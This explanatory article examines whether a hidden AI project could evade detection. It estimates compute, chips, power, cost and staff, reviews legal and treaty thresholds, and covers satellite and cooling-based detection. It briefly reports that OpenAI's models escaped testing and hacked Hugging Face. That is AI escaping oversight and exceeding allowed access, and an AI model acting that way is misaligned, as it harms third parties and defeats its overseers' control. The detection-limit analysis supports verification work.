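# Could a small secret team build capable AI without being detected?

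## What the question asks and who is asking

A hidden project is an AI development effort whose operators try to conceal its existence or purpose from those who would act on it, such as a regulator, a treaty inspector or a rival state. AI governance researchers ask whether a small group could build a capable system this way before anyone stopped it. The question now has practical importance because the European Union and several US states have laws that apply to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and researchers have drafted treaties that would ban the largest models. Developers who intend to comply will report to the authorities, but the authorities can enforce the rules against other developers only if someone outside can find their projects.

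In July 2016, when OpenAI was a research laboratory less than a year old, Sutskever, Amodei and Altman (2016) listed four problems in *Special projects* for which OpenAI wanted to recruit machine learning experts. The first was to detect whether anyone was using a "covert breakthrough AI system". They reasoned that as more organizations and money went into AI research, it became more likely that one organization would make a breakthrough, keep it secret and use the system maliciously. They suggested watching the news, financial markets and online games, where a finished system would leave traces by acting. This approach would detect a system's use rather than its construction. Later work has mostly looked at the earlier stage, while systems are being built, and at hardware, because the methods that came to dominate AI need a great deal of it.

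### How developers train a model

A current general-purpose AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. First, in pre-training, the model goes through an enormous body of text predicting each next piece, and the training program corrects the parameters a little after each error. Then, in post-training, developers adjust the parameters further, either by training on chosen examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning).

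The computation needed to build an AI model is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, excluding earlier experiments and running the finished model for users. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computation.

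Developers do this work on AI chips, which carry out many such operations in parallel. The common yardstick is the H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. A single H100 would need about 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so developers link thousands of chips together in data centers, buildings with enough power and cooling to run them. Because there are many kinds of AI chip, analysts count hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing speed.

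### Capable, small, hidden, detected

Each of the main words in the question has more than one meaning, and the answer depends on which is chosen. "Capable" may mean as good as a particular past model, such as GPT-4, which according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) was the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental tasks, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods.) A hidden project with this fixed target has an easier task every year, because improvements in algorithmic efficiency reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. "Capable" may also mean as good as the best current models. Those keep improving, so the hidden team would have to keep pace with companies that can buy and hire openly.

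Most people who worry about hidden projects are thinking of a danger line, the point at which a system could do some particular grave harm. California's law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk in similar terms, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than a billion dollars' worth of property, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. Nobody can translate such a line into FLOP with any confidence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) admit this about the limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that MIRI's summary condenses. They chose low limits because they thought setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low. A compute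 threshold, an amount of training compute or hardware above which a rule applies, is a substitute for the danger line, used because inspectors can in principle count chips and operations but have no comparable way to measure danger.

"Small" may describe the people or the machines. Ten engineers with a rich backer could run a whole data center, while a university department of two hundred may share a few dozen chips. Each kind of smallness weakens different signals, meaning observable signs of a hidden project such as power use, a purchase record or a departing employee. A project with fewer people has fewer who might talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, rate whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use but of unclear effectiveness, because so much depends on the number and loyalty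 of the accomplices. A project with fewer chips produces less heat and can use a less conspicuous building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare detection methods at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, and these four sizes are convenient test cases for judging a hidden project's chances.

Much of the literature on inspection deliberately leaves out the lower end of that range. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. They conclude that states could eventually become confident of catching violations if a good deal of engineering research succeeds. That conclusion does not carry over to a hundred chips in a warehouse.

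"Hidden" can simply mean unannounced. Commercial AI work is often unannounced, so outsiders may not know about a training run even if nobody has concealed it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, working from permits, company documents and satellite images, has identified the facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This doesn't show that the other 85% are being kept secret, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. The operators of a hidden project take active steps to keep an authority or a rival from learning of it. Koopmanschap and Barten assess detection methods for both unconcealed and concealed sites. When sites are concealed, they cannot rule out hidden facilities even at 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

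Operators may also hide only the purpose of their work, by doing forbidden training in a known data center. Baker and colleagues therefore give the inspector two separate jobs. One is to account for what the known data centers are doing, and the other is to make sure there are no unknown ones or large, scattered collections of chips that could be used instead.

"Detected" can mean that an authority suspects a project exists, knows where it is, or has proof that would satisfy a court or a treaty body. How much the authority needs depends on what it wants to do next. Under the MIRI draft, a state with a suspicion could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit by neutral inspectors. A state that received a formal inquiry would have five days to respond. Sanctions, or in the last resort a targeted cyber or military attack, would require credible evidence that someone was trying to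 build superintelligence. A false alarm, in which a detection method flags an innocent site, buyer or person, would do little harm if it led only to an inquiry but could kill people if it led to an attack.

Detection means that an outside authority gets enough evidence of a hidden project to act before the project reaches its goal. A whistleblower who comes forward a year after the operators finish their model may help prosecutors, but the project has already succeeded. How long the authority has depends on the project's starting point and its target. As a rough indication of pace, Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if only the United States stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A group starting further back would need longer and would give off signals throughout that time.

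### Who needs the answer

Regulators need an answer to enforce thresholds already in law, and the drafters of international limits need one to know whether their own thresholds, which are far from the legal ones, could work.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Line | Consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^23 FLOP | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose, and its provider must document it |
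| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a report on release and report serious incidents |
| MIRI draft treaty | Proposal | 10^22 FLOP | The developer must report the run and obtain approval |
| MIRI draft treaty | Proposal | 10^23 FLOP in post-training | Ban |
| MIRI draft treaty | Proposal | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
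| MIRI draft treaty | Proposal | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must move to a monitored facility |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can contest the classification. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of it becoming known that it will. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, points out that notification can fall due before training ends, since providers plan their compute in advance and should estimate the total before a large run. Providers must also keep records of training, computing resources and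 energy consumption, which the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, can request.

This provides little early warning of a hidden project, because the duties fall on those who place a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models counts internal use as placing on the market only where the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the Union. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. A group that trained a model in secret and kept it to itself would seem to have no obligations to the Commission until it used the model in ways that affected other people. The Commission can classify a model on its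 own initiative if nobody has notified it, but it first has to become aware of the model, which a hidden project would try to prevent.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. The office can send these requests only to providers it knows about. It is more likely to learn of others through the whistleblower tool it has also launched.

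The 10^25 threshold may not last. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when improvements in algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were about to pass the threshold and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission has since described the threshold as under review in its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models will raise the threshold as the industry grows. But Koopmanschap and Barten, who are concerned with dangerous capabilities, argue that a threshold must fall over time to keep covering them, because developers need less and less compute to reach them.

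California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A person becomes a "frontier developer" when they start training a model of that size, but the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require a report at that point. The developer must publish a transparency report when it makes the model available to third parties. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A hidden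 project with revenue below $500 million that released nothing and had no critical safety incident could stay silent without breaking any of these rules.

The legislators saw part of the difficulty. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether to update the definitions, weighing, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under the law. Other changes may come sooner. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

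New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most advanced models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares them with California's. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It has not become law. If it did, enforcers would have to find banned systems by their capabilities, which are harder to observe from outside than a building full of chips.

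Treaty drafters need an answer because their agreements depend on detecting violations. MIRI's draft envisages a coalition led by the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues assume that every party will want assurance that the others have no secret projects. The draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

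The hardware rule is stricter than a register of owners. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025 and roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, would have to move into a facility under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s, which an owner could keep outside such a facility, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Running continuously, they would pass the 10^22 FLOP threshold for monitoring in about a week and the 10^24 FLOP threshold for the ban in about two years. Better algorithms could make a smaller run just as dangerous, and the draft restricts research on them as well. To enforce the hardware limit in full, inspectors would have to search for sites about a sixth the size of the smallest of the four test cases.

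Other drafters ask for much less. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four name a threshold, and the outright bans among them start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the same hidden project could grossly violate one treaty and be of no interest to inspectors under another.

Three answers recur. The first is that large projects cannot hide. Koopmanschap and Barten give this some support, judging that satellites and other methods would still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody were concealing them. The second is that small projects will soon be able to hide, because detection becomes much harder below that size and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The third is that hidden projects can exist but will probably fall behind, because people who cannot openly hire, buy or share their work will make slower progress.

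## Working out what a hidden project would need

How easily a project can hide depends first on how much equipment it needs. Nobody knows how much training compute, measured in FLOP, makes a model dangerous, so an analyst has to start with an existing model whose abilities have been tested, estimate the compute used to train it, and calculate how many chips could do that much computation in the time available. The number of chips then gives rough estimates of the power, money and staff required. These first estimates are too low because they cover only the final training run.

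### From FLOP to chips and days

One formula does most of the work:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × speed per chip × share of speed achieved × 86,400)

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The speed per chip is the manufacturer's maximum, about 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100. No training run sustains that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The formula includes the share of the maximum that they achieve, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster of H100s. At that share, 100 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days. In the same time, 1,000 perform 10^25, 10,000 perform 10^26, and 100,000 perform 10^27.

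In under ten months, a project with 100 H100-equivalents could cross the compute threshold above which the MIRI draft treaty bans training, one with 1,000 could cross the EU's notification threshold, and one with 10,000 could cross California's.

The share of peak speed achieved is the least certain number in the formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed only 15% to 35% for the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. At those shares, 100 chips would need between eleven months and just over two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A team without experienced engineers would probably take close to two years. Training in less precise arithmetic is faster. Denain and Wu use a speed about 50% higher for 8-bit training than for the usual 16-bit training, which would shorten a run by a third.

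A run of 290 days is close to the practical maximum. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep runs below about nine months. A hidden project that trained for longer to make up for having few chips would also give the authorities more time to find it.

An authority can use the formula to estimate how many chips a hidden project would need. A project aiming for 10^26 FLOP within six months would need about 16,000 H100-equivalents. These need not all be in one building. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers.

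### Power, money and staff

| H100-equivalents | Final run possible in 290 days | Peak power | Hardware cost | Staff on a typical company's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^24 FLOP | 150 kW | $1.9–4.5 million | about 5 |
| 1,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 MW | $19–45 million | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 15 MW | $190–450 million | about 500 |
| 100,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 150 MW | $1.9–4.5 billion | about 5,000 |

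The power column assumes 1.5 kW per chip, more than twice the 700 watts that an H100 draws by itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) multiplies the chip's own power by 2.03 to allow for the rest of the server and the network. It then multiplies by the ratio of the whole site's power to that of its computing equipment, which was about 1.10 for specialized AI data centers in 2025. The result is 1.56 kW. The largest system in the paper's data, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kW each. Since 300 MW is as much power as 250,000 households use, the smallest of the four projects would use as much as about 125 households and the largest as much as about 125,000.

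A hidden project might be less efficient than this. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the average American data center has much higher overhead than a specialized one, and with average overhead each H100 would need nearly 2 kW. Newer chips would need less power for the same computation. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. All these power figures are for peak demand, and average consumption is usually lower.

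The upper hardware prices are for H100s. Epoch AI puts the price of the bare chip at $26,000 in 2025. Pilz and colleagues multiply chip prices by 1.64 for the server and 1.23 for the network between servers, then take off 15% for a bulk discount. That brings an H100 to about $45,000. The lower prices are for Nvidia's GB300, a newer chip that delivers 2.33 times as much computing per dollar. Colossus cost about $35,000 a chip, between the two. Pilz and colleagues think their method could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and a small secret buyer might not get the discount. These prices exclude the building, which would add about $18,000 per chip at the $11.7 million per megawatt that Pilz and colleagues quote for data centers.

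A group could also rent chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that actual rentals in mid-October averaged $2.74 per chip-hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, renting 100 chips for 290 days would cost $1.9 million, and each larger size would cost ten times as much as the one before.

The staff column is the weakest part of the table because no formula connects chips with people. It is based on how AI companies divide their spending. Computing accounts for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. Renting one H100 for a year costs about $24,000, so a project with the same balance would spend $15,000 to $20,000 per chip on everything else. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic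 at around $350,000 a year. At that salary, the money would pay for about five people per hundred chips. But a company's other spending also covers offices, sales and customer support, which a hidden project could mostly do without. The table's staff figures for the two larger sizes are therefore much higher than a hidden project would need.

### Where known models fall

The next table applies the formula to models whose training compute is known or estimated. Each entry is the time the final training run would take at 40% of peak speed.

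| Model | Training compute | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.2 years | 4 months | 12 days | 1 day |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 16 years | 19 months | 8 weeks | 6 days |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 FLOP | under 79 years | under 8 years | under 290 days | under 29 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 400 years | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |

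DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek built it on its earlier model DeepSeek-V3, which accounts for roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP of the total. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. Training GPT-4 took five times as much compute, yet GPT-4 is much weaker on both kinds of problem. Neither model is close to the best available now. The top score on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

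When nobody outside a lab has a FLOP figure for a model, it can be estimated from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Its successor, GPT-5, took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model, and that GPT-5 still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4.

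The figures for Claude are the newest and matter most to a judge. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, published figures on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. On the face of it, a hidden project with 10,000 H100-equivalents could train such a model in under ten months.

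A secret team could do so only if it knew what Anthropic knows. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. A secret team using published methods would need more compute, perhaps much more. McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss strong models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which, on the scale of the four sizes, lowers the line from 10,000 chips to 1,000.

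The news alarmed some people who had hoped to control AI by monitoring hardware. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the Anthropic figure includes post-training as well as pre-training. backslashN argued that some plans for an international agreement let developers share better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a leading model, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough too.

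Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers most of the year's models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov supposed that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and guessed that methods discovered since then could achieve the same result with 10^26. If those guesses are right, 10,000 chips would be just enough for a hidden team with this year's best methods to match the strongest Claude models, and 1,000 would be too few.

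### What the final run leaves out

Before the final run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with all spending on computing for research and development at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. Total spending was $5 billion at OpenAI, $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax, which suggests that final runs are a minority of spending regardless of a company's size. The estimates for the two Chinese companies are rough, and MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its video models.

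A hidden project would therefore need four to ten times the chip time of the final run. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete the final run for a model like DeepSeek-R1 in four months, but with experiments in the same proportion the whole effort would take between one and a half and three and a half years. If the project had to do all its own research, only 100 to 230 of its 1,000 chips would in effect be available for the final run. The smallest project could not build such a model from scratch in any useful time.

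A hidden team could probably skip some experiments by copying what others have learned. Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did and Z.ai didn't, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a firm conclusion from three companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives better evidence that copying works. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But companies that copy still spend more on experiments than on final runs. A multiplier of four seems a fair starting point for a capable team that follows published methods, and one close to ten for a team trying something new.

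According to Epoch AI, the final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, but the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably larger, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic's spending suggests a similar imbalance. Epoch AI reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, while renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost around $190 million at October 2026 prices. An inspector who looks only for one huge run will underestimate how much hardware a project uses and may miss its most visible part.

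Post-training has also become a larger part of developing a model. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly a hundred times more compute in pre-training than afterwards. Then developers found ways to make good use of far more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. Kaplan's article reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies ran some of these tests under different conditions, so small gaps mean little.

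Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time producing attempts at a task rather than learning from them. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at less than 20% of their peak speed during this kind of training. If a project did half of its FLOP this way at 10% of peak speed, and the rest at the formula's 40%, it would take two and a half times as long as the formula predicts.

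A team that starts from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, skips pre-training. Epoch AI illustrates the proportions with a model that costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. At October's prices, $2 million would rent 100 H100s for about 300 days, so even the smallest project could afford the post-training. But that figure dates from 2025, and by then developers of the best models had begun to increase post-training compute very quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026).

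Finally, the project would need computing power to run the finished model. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on answering users in 2024, about a quarter of its computing bill. A hidden project would have no customers and could spend far less, unless it aimed to run many copies at once, for example to do research or attack computer systems. It would then need its chips, and the power for them, long after training finished.

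### How many people it takes

There is less evidence about staff than about chips. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report credits about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff, for a model whose final training run used about 2,000 H800 chips. That is a small staff by industry standards, but it would be hard for so many people to keep a secret, although only some of them would have had to understand the whole project.

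Smaller groups have done well when they had a result to copy. Epoch AI's essay on compute-poor developers describes a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. But AlphaFold 2 is a specialized system, and its training run was tiny compared with those of today's language models. The case is therefore better evidence of how fast skilled people can rebuild a known design than of how few people could build a general model.

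Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so a hidden team of twenty would cost $2 million to $4 million a year, or $7 million at American rates. That is small next to the $190 million or more that 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost, though with only 100 chips, the people would cost as much as the hardware. A backer with plenty of money but few trusted recruits would therefore run short of people long before running short of hardware.

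AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, could ease that shortage. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that AI tools made research engineering about 1.4 times faster at the start of the year and about 1.6 times faster at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. On the simplest reading of the later figure, ten engineers with these tools could do the work of sixteen without them. A whole project speeds up less, because faster coding doesn't make training runs or experiments finish sooner.

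Agents have improved since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, concluded in November 2026 that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. It is even harder for outsiders to judge the effect of these abilities inside a leading company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see internal evidence but redacted most of what they found informative, saying it could help other developers. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

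In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on ordinary tasks from its own research, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Such agents can still save employees a great deal of time. For now, anyone estimating what a hidden team would need should assume that agents let it manage with perhaps a third fewer engineers, and should revise that assumption every few months.

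Running agents also takes computing power. If the team uses its own chips, it has fewer left for training, which matters a good deal when it has only 100 or 1,000 H100-equivalents. If it pays for access to a commercial model instead, another company will have records of its work.

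## Checking electricity, heat and buildings

Computer chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a cluster's operators must supply power and remove heat for as long as it runs. An authority can look for both without knowing anything about the people involved. At 1.5 kW per chip, the four test cases would draw about 0.15, 1.5, 15 and 150 MW.

### What a site looks like from outside

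Epoch AI's *Methodology* for surveying large AI data centers describes the features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory. Rectangular cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row alongside. Transformers in a nearby substation reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. In the United States a substation is usually an open grey slab covered in equipment, while in China it is often inside a building.

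Construction is easier to see than operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the stages an analyst can follow, from land clearing through the foundations, steel frame and roof to the cooling and power equipment. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, which gives a searcher many chances to notice one. A finished site changes little, and the cars outside show only that staff are probably at work. Smaller data centers can go into existing buildings, so there may be no construction to see.

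The type of cooling equipment gives a rough idea of a site's size, and Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what the three smaller sizes of site would need. They allow about 1 kW per chip, so their site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 MW. At that load, operators normally use cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, or large water-cooled chillers (refrigeration plants). Such towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The facility would fit in about 2,000 square meters, and buildings that size seldom need so much cooling. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Three percent of several million buildings is still a lot, but the towers on ordinary buildings are mostly small rooftop units, while a data center of this size would have a tall array on the ground.

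| H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment visible outside | Where else the same equipment is common | Data centers worldwide with at least this load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning condensers beside a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 (above 0.1 MW) |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, long boxes on a pad or roof | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | Roughly 1,325–30,000 |
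| 10,000 | Tall cooling-tower arrays or large chiller plants | Much larger buildings | 335–1,325 (above 10 MW) |
| 100,000 | Several very large cooling towers, or long rows of chillers | Heavy industry, other large data centers | No separate estimate |

Koopmanschap and Barten's cooling analysis stops at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but images of existing data centers suggest how much cooling equipment a site ten times that size would need. In images of a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated that they could remove about 210 MW of heat. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. At that rate, a 150 MW site would need about five such towers.

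The last column matters because any innocent data center could cause a false alarm. The counts come from a 2023 industry survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They gave the range for sites above 10 MW with 70% confidence and thought it was probably too low, because they were missing company-owned data centers and many Chinese ones. Developers have built many more since, so the true figure is now almost certainly higher. Pilz and Heim gave no figure for sites above 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten inferred the range in the table from the other two. It is too wide to be much use to an inspector.

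### Satellite images

Satellite images are the most useful physical evidence for a foreign government or a treaty body, because anyone can buy them for almost any location and the state that hosts a site cannot prevent it. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 provides free images with ten-meter pixels, which are enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Identifying a substation or a row of generators requires a resolution of about 50 centimeters, and counting the fans on a chiller requires 30 centimeters or finer.

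The usual claim that satellites can find sites above about 10 MW rests on a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW and included a small university cluster. They do not say how many larger sites he tested, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. If he tested 30, for example, a program that misses one large site in ten would have had about a 4% chance of a perfect score, so the test could rule out only miss rates above about 10%.

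Clymer's sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument about cooling towers suggests that it is near the top, because the distinctive equipment disappears below about 5 MW. But they admit that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

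The limit is really on power, so more chips can stay beneath it as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has the processing speed of 1.11 million H100s and uses 946 MW for its computing equipment, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of similar hardware would use 8.5 MW for computing. Adding the 20% to 50% that Epoch AI allows for cooling and other overheads brings the total to between 10 and 13 MW. That is just above the limit, and the same computing power could well fall below it with the next generation of chips.

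A program that recognizes data centers in images still needs an image of the right place. The Federation of American Scientists, in a report by a trained imagery analyst, considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look like any other industrial building. It recommends them mainly for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one pass over a country the size of France would cost around $8 million at the lowest price and $165 million at $300 per square kilometer. A government could afford that, especially one with its own satellites, but somebody would have to check every building the program flagged. Clouds also block ordinary cameras, which is a serious problem in rainy regions.

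The Federation's study of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates shows what images can add once a searcher knows where to look. An image from May 2024 shows fenced construction yards at the site five months before the builder, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was close to complete only around August. But the analyst already had the coordinates, so the study is weak evidence that anyone would have picked out those yards in May 2024.

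### Aerial and heat images

Planes and drones can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail than satellites. This can settle some doubtful cases at 1,000 H100-equivalents, but the images show only the outside of the building. A state can also refuse permission to fly in its airspace, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state hiding a large project is the most likely to refuse. Aerial images are therefore mainly useful to a government searching its own territory or to inspectors with treaty rights.

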